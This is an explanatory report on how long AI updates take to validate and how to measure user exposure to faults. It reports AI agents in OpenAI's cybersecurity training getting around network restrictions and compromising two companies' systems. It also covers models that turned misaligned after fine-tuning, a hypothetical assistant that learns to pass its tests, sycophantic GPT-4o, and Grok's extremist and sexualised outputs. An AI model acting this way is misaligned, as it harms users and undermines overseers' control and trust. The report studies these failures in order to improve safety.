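# How long it takes to validate an AI system after a major update, and the risk to users in the meantime

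## What an update changes and what it means to validate it

Developers change AI systems while people are using them. Some changes are large enough that earlier test results may no longer hold. Someone then has to validate the system, which means gathering new evidence that it is fit and safe for its purpose. This takes time, and users may already have the new version before it is done.

On 7 October 2026 OpenAI began to put a new model, GPT-6, behind the Chat tab of its chatbot ChatGPT. Paying customers got it first and free users from the next day, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Although the product kept its name, any safety tests run on the Chat tab in September had tested GPT-6's predecessor. Those results were no evidence about GPT-6's safety, though OpenAI may have tested the new model thoroughly before releasing it. A new test of one model would not have covered everyone,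 because paying customers received GPT-6 Sol and free users received a different model, GPT-6 Luna.

### Kinds of update

A language model's behaviour comes partly from its weights, the numbers set during training, and partly from what the developer places around them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes after release by layer. Model-layer changes alter the weights. System-layer changes leave the weights alone and alter the surrounding parts, such as the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), the filters that screen requests and answers, the tools the model can use, or the routing that picks which model handles a request. At the surface layer, the public chatbot may differ from the version other companies reach through the API, the interface for programmers.

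The dated examples below come from OpenAI's notes on ChatGPT and from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

| What changes | New weights? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | Yes | GPT-6 enters the Chat tab, 7 October 2026 |
| Further training of an existing model | Yes | GPT-5 Instant learns to respond better to users in distress, 3 October 2025 |
| System prompt | No | GPT-5.2 Instant gets a more conversational personality, 22 January 2026 |
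| Routing | No | ChatGPT sends some sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead of a reasoning model, 3 October 2025 |
| Thinking time | No | GPT-5.2 Thinking spends less time on an answer, 10 January 2026 |
| Tools | No | ChatGPT can read iCloud mail and change calendar entries, 27 October 2026 |

OpenAI meant the thinking-time change to shorten two settings, but it accidentally shortened a third, Extended, which it restored on 4 February, 25 days later. A content filter can also change how a system behaves. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Microsoft's Azure cloud service applies one by default that OpenAI's own API lacks, so the same GPT-5 model behaves differently depending on where a customer buys it. They also note that most rules on AI apply to a model's weights, while many changes happen elsewhere. An update is major when it puts earlier test results in doubt, whichever part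 of the system it changes.

### Why a small change can spread

Further training targets one behaviour but adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that produce all of its behaviour. What a model learned about refusing harmful requests is stored in the same weights as its other abilities. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) collects experiments on this problem and concludes that a change in weights can change behaviour anywhere. In the best known, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code, with no other instruction, and it then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humanity. When they presented the same code as teaching material, the training had little effect. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety training.

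Misaligned answers can be rare. Dickson repeated the insecure-code experiment on nine open models and, by Kaplan's account, found misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, against 0.07% without the extra training. At the higher rate, a tester who asked a hundred similar questions would have about an even chance of seeing no misaligned answers.

Researchers disagree about why the misalignment spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the spread to a kind of character the model had before the extra training. Blocking the corresponding internal activity during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding that activity to a model without the extra training produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still treats the question as open and notes that the damage varies with the training data. Models trained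 on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice give harmful recommendations. A tester who does not know the cause therefore has little guidance on where to look.

Most of these experiments deliberately used harmful data, which a developer preparing an ordinary update would not do. In Kaplan's tests, training on correct medical advice changed the models far less than training on subtly harmful advice. There is less evidence from real products, but it points the same way. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after release. The update was meant to improve response length, but automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared successive models from four families by how often harmful prompts succeeded. For OpenAI's GPT models, that rate rose 8% overall,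 but it rose 18% for prompts with images and fell 4% for text-only prompts, so testing with text alone would have shown an improvement.

Settings can matter as much as weights. Kaplan trained a small model that can reason before it answers on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful. With reasoning on, the model looked the same as one trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. Kaplan did not test large commercial models, but the result is a reason to retest a model when its thinking time is cut. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing the exact configuration users will get, including its memory, tool rules and workflows.

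### What validation means

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, uses the definition of validation in ISO 9000, an international standard on quality management. It defines validation as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a product meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Validating an updated AI system therefore requires a stated use and enough evidence, judged against criteria chosen beforehand, that the changed system is fit and safe for that use.

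NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a future testing standard separates validation from verification, which checks whether a system matches its specification. A supplier can verify a system without knowing the customer, but validating it requires knowing the customer's needs and setting. A developer's validation of an update for general use therefore does not show whether the same update suits a hospital. The outline treats testing, meaning a strictly specified and repeatable procedure, as one method among several, and interviews with users can also count as evidence.

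Capability benchmarking is narrower. It scores models on a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems, so that they can be compared. The score doesn't set the standard a model must meet for a given job, and a model can gain ten points in mathematics while becoming worse at refusing dangerous requests. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 23*, part of Australia's rules for government agencies, lists benchmarking among several validation techniques, including consistency of responses and source attribution, and ties the choice of technique to success criteria from the design stage. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, warns against releasing an update merely because its average benchmark performance improved.

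Monitoring means watching a system in actual use, through automated flags, complaints or samples of its output. NIST notes that it is often used to confirm that a deployed system still performs as intended, so it can supply part of the evidence for validation. But that evidence comes late, after users have encountered any fault. An absence of recorded harm is also weak evidence because, according to the robotics survey, it may reflect limited use, incomplete reporting or chance.

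### Who can see what

The developer has the weights, the training data and the record of what changed, and can test any checkpoint (a saved state of the model) before release. It knows much less about how people will use the updated model. According to NIST, end users know the requirements and the setting but lack the developer's technical insight. An organisation that builds the model into its own product sees its own prompts, customers and failures, but may know little about the model beyond its name.

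External evaluators, such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute, have only the access the developer grants them. Some of the most sensitive methods for detecting a change read the model's internal activity, which, as Kaplan notes, outside evaluators of closed models usually can't access. A regulator relies largely on documents. An ordinary user sees only the model's answers and perhaps the name of its model family.

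Abraham and Bucknall measured how well outsiders can match a published safety test to the system being sold. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. All nine offered dated or versioned names through their APIs, but only two published a central list of the dated version each general name currently referred to. DeepSeek kept one name, deepseek-chat, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. None of the seven companies that also ran a public chatbot disclosed which dated version it used.

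None of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the safety report. Six also had terms of service that restricted, or plausibly restricted, benchmarking, which makes it harder for outsiders to check by experiment. These scores measure public proof, so they do not show that the companies skipped their tests. Seven published numerical safety results, and six documented substantial re-evaluation for major releases. Replicate, a hosting company, already uses a technical remedy. It labels each version with a code computed from that version's contents, so an evaluator who records the code can later confirm that nothing has changed.

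### From candidate version to monitoring

An update usually begins as a candidate version, meaning a checkpoint together with the prompt, filters and tools that the developer proposes to release with it. Automated tests come early because they take little effort to repeat. They include regression tests, which check every version for things that used to work and no longer do. Experts then probe the candidate by hand for faults that the automated tests don't cover. Next, the developer gives it to staff or a small share of customers in a limited trial, then releases it generally, often in stages. Monitoring starts when the first real user gets the version. If monitoring reveals a fault, the developer restricts, repairs or withdraws the version, and a repaired version goes back through the checks that the repair affects.

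The steps often overlap, and developers may test several checkpoints. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic states that it ran its evaluations on the final released version. But Abraham and Bucknall found that some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Taking the highest figure is a cautious way to estimate what a model could do, but it means that not every number in the report comes from the released version.

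A developer can finish validation before release by holding the update back until every agreed check is complete. It can also run automated tests before release and a longer expert review afterwards, in which case people in a limited trial use the system before its checks are finished. If a supplier changes a model without changing its name, a company that uses the model may have to do all its validation after release, because it can start checking only when the new version is already answering its customers. The company may then be using an update it has not checked at all, even if the developer has fully validated it. Some suppliers offer pinned versions, which stay fixed until the customer switches to another.

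Finishing the checks sooner protects users only from faults that those checks would find. OpenAI reverted its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because the model had become overly agreeable, a fault that the checks did not look for. Catching that kind of fault requires different tests, or monitoring that detects it quickly.

### Systems that keep learning

A test result applies to one fixed version of a system. If an evaluator asks a thousand questions over a week, the answers form a single result only if the same version gave all of them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life of a language model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the model doesn't change after the freeze, a report from one month can apply to the product in the next.

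*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) sets out a strict form of validation for AI systems that analyse data and are updated repeatedly. In each round, the validator fixes the new version, the test scenarios, the pass marks and the number of simulated studies before running any of the studies. A version can go into use only if it passes in every scenario. Each round also uses up part of an error budget that covers the system's whole life, because each update is another chance to pass by luck.

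A system that learns from its users has no natural point at which to freeze it. The Oxford piece imagines a coding assistant whose weights shift whenever a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion. Users sometimes push back when it refuses a request, mostly for honest reasons, and over thousands of exchanges it learns to give way more often. The refusal test it passed at launch no longer applies, even though nobody attacked it or scheduled an update. Continuous testing is an imperfect answer because the assistant may also learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer.

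In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that this kind of learning had not yet arrived at scale in the most advanced models. In October, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) still described weights as typically fixed after release. But agents can also change through stored memories, skills and workflow rules. The Oxford initiative considers stored information the easier problem because an operator can delete a harmful document. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 683 papers, warn that an agent may already have turned what it stored into a rule or a skill, and they found little evidence on repairing those.

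On 29 September 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, connect to a user's apps and keep working between conversations. An evaluator could test a fixed copy of one by copying its memory, tools and model together. The results would apply only to that user's agent on that day, because another user's agent with the same weights but different memories might behave differently.

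## How to measure validation time and users' exposure

Measuring how long an update took to validate, or how many people a fault reached, requires a dated record. Nine timestamps cover most updates. The dates below are for two invented updates, each with a fault that its checks missed.

| Timestamp | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Version fixed | 1 June | 1 June |
| Testing begun | 2 June | 4 June |
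| Checks complete | 11 June | 15 June |
| First user | 8 June | 16 June |
| All users | 12 June | 18 June |
| First sign of a fault | 13 June | 24 June |
| Fault recognised | 13 June | 8 July |
| First mitigation | 13 June | 9 July |
| Fault removed | 14 June | 14 July |

A candidate version is fixed when the developer stops changing it. Its checks are complete when every check agreed beforehand has a result and someone has judged that result against its criterion. The first sign of a fault is the earliest evidence pointing to it, such as a complaint, even if nobody understood that evidence at the time. The fault is recognised when someone who can act realises that it exists. A mitigation, such as switching off a feature, reduces the harm, while removal ends the fault.

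Subtracting one date from another gives the measures.

| Measure | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before testing | Version fixed to testing begun | 1 day | 3 days |
| Validation time | Version fixed to checks complete | 10 days | 14 days |
| Risk window | First user to checks complete, or zero if the checks finished first | 3 days | 0 |
| Time to first sign | First user to first sign | 5 days | 8 days |
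| Time to recognise | First sign to fault recognised | 0 | 14 days |
| Fault duration | First user to fault removed | 6 days | 28 days |

B's fault stayed live for four weeks and A's for six days, although B is the safer update when judged by its risk window. Two of those four weeks passed after the first complaint before anyone understood it. Faster validation would not have helped B's users, because nobody used the update until its checks were complete.

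Real updates can follow B's pattern. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes an instruction that the company added to its programming assistant to shorten answers. Anthropic tested the change for several weeks, saw no decline in the evaluations it ran, and released it on 16 April 2026. The instruction made the assistant worse at coding, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April. Measured against the checks Anthropic had chosen, the risk window was zero and the fault duration was four days. Another change had a bug that made the assistant forget its earlier reasoning. It passed code reviews and automated tests, was released on 26 March, and stayed faulty for 15 days.

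Two cases need rules set in advance. If a developer withdraws a version before its checks finish, the risk window ends at the withdrawal. If the developer changes the candidate during testing, the changed candidate is a new version, and its validation time starts from zero. The record should still keep the date of the first candidate. Otherwise, a developer that made a small change at the end of six weeks of testing could report a validation time of one day.

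### When a fault starts and ends

Calculating a fault's duration assumes that the fault begins with the first user and ends for everyone at once. Neither assumption was quite true of a fault in Anthropic's Claude models in August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model began going to the wrong servers on 5 August, which made the answers worse. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic, though not itself faulty, caused many more requests to go to the wrong servers.

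Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September. By 16 September the fix had reached all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud service, but it was still rolling out on Amazon's when the company published its account. The fault therefore lasted 30 days, 42 days or longer, depending on which date counts as its removal. Exposure ends when the last affected user receives the fix, so a developer that sells through several platforms needs a separate end date for each.

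Official forms have the same ambiguity. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) examines the European Commission's template for reporting serious incidents, which has fields for a start date, an end date and a date of detection but does not define them. The end could be the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. These can be far apart, since a person who followed bad medical advice may stay ill long after the developer has repaired the model. It is also unsettled whether a fault that returns after a repair is one incident or two. A practical record lists a start and end for each period in which the fault was live, and separately notes any harm that continued.

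Some dates will be guesses. Under the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, providers report the start and end dates of a serious incident, or their best approximations, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Sidhu and colleagues recommend marking each entry in an incident report as known, estimated or unknown. This matters most for the date of the first sign of a fault, because people usually identify it by searching old complaints once they know what to look for.

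The time from the first sign of a problem to its removal is also worth dividing into stages, because different delays have different remedies. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024 in four stages: detection, assignment to a team, diagnosis and mitigation. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, against 13.7% in other cloud services. Mitigation took 72% longer on average, partly because reports from people often went to the wrong team first. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the gap may have narrowed since. Only 14.5% of the severe incidents involved bad output from the model. Most of the rest were slow responses and failed deployments, which are easier to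 notice.

An average can hide a few very slow repairs. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) instead reports the times within which half and three quarters of incidents were mitigated. Three quarters were mitigated within about 32 hours in April 2025 and about 49 hours in May. The paper uses these measures because they are more useful in daily operations than extreme cases. Someone assessing safety also needs the extreme cases, since a quarter of April's incidents took longer than 32 hours and the figure doesn't show how much longer.

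### Time to build and time to check

Validation time covers only the checks that someone agreed to run, so a developer can shorten it by agreeing to fewer. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that would be harder to shorten this way. Every laboratory that builds the most capable AI systems would publish two clocks for each new generation. Time to build runs from the start of training until the system is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review defined in advance.

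The review would establish what the system can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained. The proposal uses the term "checking" rather than "understanding" because reviewers can finish a review specified in advance but may never finish understanding a system. A review completed on time can still reach wrong conclusions.

Suppose a developer's own checks take five days, while an independent review of the same version would take six weeks. The validation time is five days, the time to check is six weeks, and both figures can be accurate. The time to check is also different from the period for which a developer lets an outside evaluator use a model. If the evaluator gets two weeks and still has questions at the end, the time to check is longer than two weeks.

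A laboratory might train a system in twelve weeks and need fourteen to validate it. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such a comparison a warning indicator, not a safety threshold. They see no reason in principle why an adequate review must be shorter than training, or why people should lose control when the two take equally long. The length of a review also doesn't determine its quality. But the comparison can show that validation is falling behind, especially when the gap widens from one generation of systems to the next.

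A separate rule would govern the decision to pause. Each laboratory would publish in advance what it must finish before its next consequential step, such as training or releasing another system. The rule could require the laboratory to run particular evaluations, review serious incidents, and either resolve or openly accept each known uncertainty. One laboratory could publish its clocks and its rule without waiting for others, because doing so reveals little about its technology and does not oblige it to slow down. Under the proposal, a binding pause would come from a contract between several laboratories, since a laboratory that bound only itself could lose ground to its competitors.

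#### Who keeps the clocks

Because a laboratory can influence both numbers, Rosenbacke and colleagues would have an independent supervisor inside the laboratory run the clocks. Until such a supervisor exists, the laboratory would run them itself, publish its definitions beside the numbers and state that it did its own timing. An independent body would define what counts as a completed review. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to medical trials, in which researchers write down what will count as success before they see any results.

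They expect people to game the clocks "from the day they matter". A laboratory could start the building clock late or stop it early. A review team could declare itself finished without understanding the system, or someone could define the review so narrowly that it excludes the difficult questions. To prevent this, they propose keeping timestamped raw logs, auditing a sample of decisions, and publishing every change to the counting rules, along with any open questions and dissent. The supervisor would also time each stage of building separately.

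Reporting a separate time for each stage would expose manipulation in either direction. Starting the clock late makes the building time look shorter, which makes the comparison with checking time look worse. A laboratory that wanted to appear careful would instead count months of early experiments as building time.

The clocks are still a proposal, and the paper acknowledges that the governance theory it draws on does not establish that the proposed measures will work. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

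#### A signal seen in May and understood in July

The record should include the time between the first sign of a problem and its recognition, as an incident at OpenAI shows. AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of two companies' systems between May and July 2026, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* by the UN-appointed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers saw some of the unauthorised activity in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

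The company therefore took about two months from the first sign to recognize the problem, even with full access to its own systems. The paper does not derive a general ratio of building time to checking time from this one case, but it argues that the interval between a signal and an adequate assessment of it is worth recording in its own right. A laboratory could publish a short checking time and still take months to act on what its staff had already seen.

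### Review debt

Rosenbacke and colleagues think it matters more whether a developer carries review debt, meaning important questions about one version that are still open when the developer trains or releases the next. These questions might concern an unexplained incident or a new ability that nobody has assessed.

Validation delays grow when a developer finishes new versions faster than it can review them. Suppose a developer finishes a version every eight weeks, and its only review team needs ten weeks for each. The first review ends ten weeks after the first version is ready. The second version has to wait two weeks for the team, the third has to wait four, and the wait grows by two weeks with each version. The review of the fifth version ends 18 weeks after that version was ready, by which time the developer has finished the seventh. Any fault the review finds in the fifth version may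 by then also be in the sixth and seventh.

A second review team would stop the queue from growing. The next version would still arrive two weeks before each review ended, but this need not create much debt. If the team answers the important questions in the first six weeks and spends the last four on minor ones, little of consequence remains open when the next version arrives. A team that finishes every review in three weeks but leaves the hardest questions unanswered builds up debt despite its excellent time. This is another reason to treat the comparison of clocks only as a warning.

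Measuring review debt therefore requires a list of unanswered questions. Each entry should record the question, its importance, the version that raised it, the date and the person responsible. The number of important questions still open at each training run or release, together with the age of the oldest, gives a rough measure of the debt. Questions that someone has accepted without answering should stay on the list under a separate heading, because otherwise a developer could clear its debt just by accepting them.

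### Counting the uses a fault affects

Durations alone don't show how many people met a fault. Exposure does, and the calculation for one day multiplies three numbers: how many times people used the system, the share of those uses that went to the new version, and the fraction of uses in which the fault occurred. Adding up the days gives the total:

E = Σ N(t) × s(t) × f(t)

N(t) is the number of uses on day t, s(t) is the share of those uses on the new version, and f(t) is the fault rate within that share. A use can be a conversation, a single request or a task given to an agent, as long as all three numbers are based on the same unit. The result is an expected count, so the actual number will vary around it.

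If a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and a fault affects 1 in every 10,000, there will be 1,000 faulty conversations a day at full release, or a total of 5,000 if the developer removes the fault after five days. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change | Faulty conversations |
|---|---|
| None | 5,000 |
| 20 million conversations a day | 10,000 |
| Only 1% of conversations on the new version | 50 |
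| Fault in 1 of 1,000 conversations | 50,000 |
| Fault in 1 of 1 million conversations | 50 |
| Removal after one day | 1,000 |
| Removal after 30 days | 30,000 |
| Share of 1% for two days, 10% for two days, then 100% for one day | 1,220 |

Because the factors multiply, cutting any one of them to a tenth cuts exposure to a tenth. A developer can set the share directly but rarely knows the fault rate before release, because measuring a rate as low as 1 in 10,000 takes a great many tests.

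The share also affects how quickly anyone notices a fault. Suppose that only 1 in 100 faulty conversations leads to a report that the developer recognises, and that removing the fault then takes two days. On average, the first such report arrives after about two and a half hours at full release and after about ten days at a 1% share. In both cases, roughly 100 faulty conversations have taken place by then. During the repair, full release adds 2,000 more and the 1% release adds 20. In total, the fault lasts about two days and affects about 2,100 conversations at full release, compared with 12 days and about 120 conversations at a 1% share. Comparing only the durations would favour full release, even though it affects more than 17 times as many conversations.

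Fault rates can change while a fault is live, so the formula adds up days instead of multiplying one average by the duration. In the misrouting at Anthropic, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers at first, but 16% did in the worst hour, on 31 August. With steady traffic, one hour at the higher rate affects as many requests as 20 hours at the lower rate. Multiplying the initial rate by the whole duration would therefore have underestimated the total number of affected requests.

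Developers should count affected users separately from affected uses. Anthropic found that about 30% of the people using Claude Code, its programming assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. That share is far above 0.8% because people send many messages. Even at a constant 0.8%, a person who sent 45 independent requests would have about a 30% chance of encountering the fault at least once. The actual requests were not independent, because once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. Some users were therefore affected much more than others. For a fault like this, a developer should report the number of affected uses, the number of affected users, and how many times the worst-affected users encountered it.

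### Weighting by severity

The basic formula counts a misplaced comma the same as a dangerous drug dose. Weighting each kind of fault by its severity corrects this, but the choice of weight can then determine which kind contributes more to exposure. Suppose that in the five-day example a formatting fault occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations and a wrong drug dose in 1 of 1 million, giving 5,000 formatting faults and 50 wrong doses. If a wrong dose counts as 1,000 formatting faults, wrong doses contribute ten times as much weighted exposure as formatting faults, but if it counts as 50, they contribute half as much. The order reverses at a weight of 100, and the usage data doesn't show whether the weight should be higher or lower than that.

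Other fields have methods for combining how often something happens with how bad it is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes FAIR, a cybersecurity method that estimates how often threats occur, how vulnerable a system is and how large the losses would be. It gives each a range of values and combines them by simulation. Software vulnerabilities also have standard severity scores, which have a newer version for AI. But Jackson and colleagues note that the cybersecurity methods assume human attackers whose abilities change slowly. Methods from nuclear power and aerospace assume that engineers can list the ways a system fails, while a language model can fail in ways that conceal the error.

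Harm is hard to measure largely because it happens outside the system. A wrong dose does nothing if a pharmacist catches it but may kill a patient if nobody does, and the developer's logs look the same in both cases. Sidhu and colleagues note that when someone first files a report, it may be hard to assess how many people were harmed and whether the harm can be repaired, so they suggest leaving such details to a later report. Reporting frameworks also differ in what they count. The European Commission's focuses narrowly on users, while the OECD's includes groups such as children and businesses.

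A single total is also open to an ethical objection, because enough formatting faults can outweigh a death. Some arms control treaties, by contrast, ban a weapon outright because their drafters considered its risks intolerable however rarely they occurred. A developer can keep minor faults from hiding grave ones by publishing a separate count for each level of severity. Beside any total, it can state the weights it used and show the results under a higher and a lower set. Readers who disagree with the weights can then apply their own.

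### What the numbers hide

"Checks complete" means only that someone finished the checks on a list, and whoever wrote the list chose what to leave out. Dropping a slow test shortens the validation time and can reduce the risk window to zero without making anyone safer. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations on its instruction to shorten answers, one showed a 3% drop in performance. A published validation time therefore needs to include the list of checks, the name of whoever approved the list, and any changes made to it after testing began.

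Some faults are never timestamped because nobody notices them. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified incidents from court documents, regulatory filings and companies' own accounts. Of the 36 publicly verifiable incidents, 53% were silent, meaning that people found them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months later. This is a small sample by a single researcher, and cases that reach a court are more likely than most to be ones that monitoring missed. The sample also excludes faults that nobody found. Bajaj cites one system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of measurement while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5, which a team monitoring only accuracy would have missed.

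Unnoticed faults distort the average fault duration. If a developer finds eight faults within five days each and misses two others, its recorded average is five days or less. If it then installs better monitoring and discovers the other two after six months, the average rises sharply, although its users are better off. Comparing developers by this average can therefore favor the one that looks less carefully. The average is easier to interpret when it is reported with the number of faults found and how people found each one.

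Averages across users can hide the people most at risk. Suppose the fault in the 10-million-conversation example occurs only when someone mentions suicide, which happens in 1 in 1,000 conversations. The overall fault rate is still 1 in 10,000, but the rate among the 10,000 daily conversations that mention suicide is 1 in 10. Rates can differ as sharply between platforms. Anthropic's misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at its worst, but it peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

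Breaking the figures down by group requires information about users that a developer may not have or may not want its staff to see. Anthropic found that its privacy rules, which limit when engineers can read conversations, slowed its search for the 2025 faults. A developer can count some groups without anyone reading the text, for instance by having an automated classifier label conversations by topic and reporting only totals. For a rare topic, the classifier's mistakes can outnumber the real cases, so someone has to measure its error rate before relying on the breakdown.

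## Updates whose faults were found only after release

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, have each released updates whose faults reached users before the company understood them. The companies have published enough dates to reconstruct most of these cases, but they were explaining their own mistakes, and reporters who investigated the same events sometimes give different accounts.

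### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of its GPT-4o model. It was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people at the expense of sound answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be dangerous for people who had mental health problems or relied on the chatbot emotionally.

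| Timestamp | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|
| Version fixed | Not published |
| Testing begun | Not published |
| Checks complete | Before 24 April |
| First user | 24 April, apart from a small earlier trial |
| All users | 25 April |
| First sign of a fault | Before release, from expert testers |
| Fault recognised | Sunday 27 April |
| First mitigation | Late on 27 April, a change to the system prompt |
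| Fault removed | About 29 April, after a 24-hour rollback |

The fault lasted about five days. OpenAI had finished its agreed checks before the general release, so the risk window was zero for everyone except the people in the trial, who used the version while the checks were under way. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the validation time, because the company has not said when it finalized the version or began testing it.

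#### How training produced the fault

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and their relative weights shape the finished model's behaviour.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The update included other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. OpenAI's early conclusion was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.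 If so, the problem arose only from the combination, and more testing of the separate changes would not have revealed it.

#### What the checks found

The new version generally did well in offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions without involving users. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, including emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

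Experts also tested the model by talking to it, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover it, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' misgivings against the update's good scores. It released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

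The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared. Its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions that OpenAI had just used to train the model, so a model that had learned to flatter people would be expected to do well. Another month of testing would have made the result more precise but no better as a measure of sycophancy.

Reporting by the New York Times puts more of the blame on the decision to release than on the tests. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of that reporting, says the version won its A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic, but managers approved it anyway to favour engagement. OpenAI describes its testers as vaguely uneasy, whereas the Times reports that a team correctly identified the fault before release.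 OpenAI needed a test for sycophancy if the testers were only uneasy, but a rule letting them stop a release if they had already identified the problem. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the evidence was a matter of judgement.

The removal date in the table is also less certain than it appears. According to The Decoder, the rollback restored a March version that had its own sycophancy problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails that March from people having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. The rollback therefore removed what the April update had added but left some older sycophancy in place.

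#### How many people it affected

OpenAI put the number of people using ChatGPT at 500 million a week. That is an upper limit on how many could have encountered the fault in those few days, not an estimate of how many were harmed. Flattery posed little risk to someone who asked for a spreadsheet formula, but it could have been dangerous for someone who asked whether to stop taking a medicine. Estimating exposure would require the share of conversations in which the model was harmfully agreeable, which OpenAI has not published. If the model had seriously misled one weekly user in a million, the total would be 500 people, and at one in 10,000 it would be 50,000.

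### Two faults in Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok publicly answers questions on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, a code change restored instructions that xAI had retired. By the next morning the company was seeing antisemitic replies, and some of Grok's posts praised Hitler. xAI switched the chatbot off after the change had been live for 16 hours, according to a company statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

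xAI then experimented with the instructions to find the ones responsible. One told Grok to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, which led it to echo extremist posts instead of declining to respond. Another told it not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. The company removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

This was much faster than OpenAI's response in April, probably mostly because the fault was obvious without careful measurement. The chatbot praised Hitler in public, whereas excessive agreement happens in private and many users enjoy it.

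xAI's statement did not describe any tests of the change before release. The company had already promised better controls that year, after Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in conversations. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* lists constant monitoring among the promises, along with measures to stop employees from changing the system prompt without permission. The July instructions arrived through a change elsewhere in the code, which a lock on the prompt itself might not have prevented.

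#### Image editing, winter 2025–26

The following winter a new Grok feature let people alter photographs. In late December users began asking it to undress women and children in real photos, and Grok posted the results publicly. Requests rose sharply after Elon Musk, who owns xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, count more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

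Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised.

| Who | Material | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 images, 1–7 January | At least 41% showed sexualised women, or 1.8 million in total |
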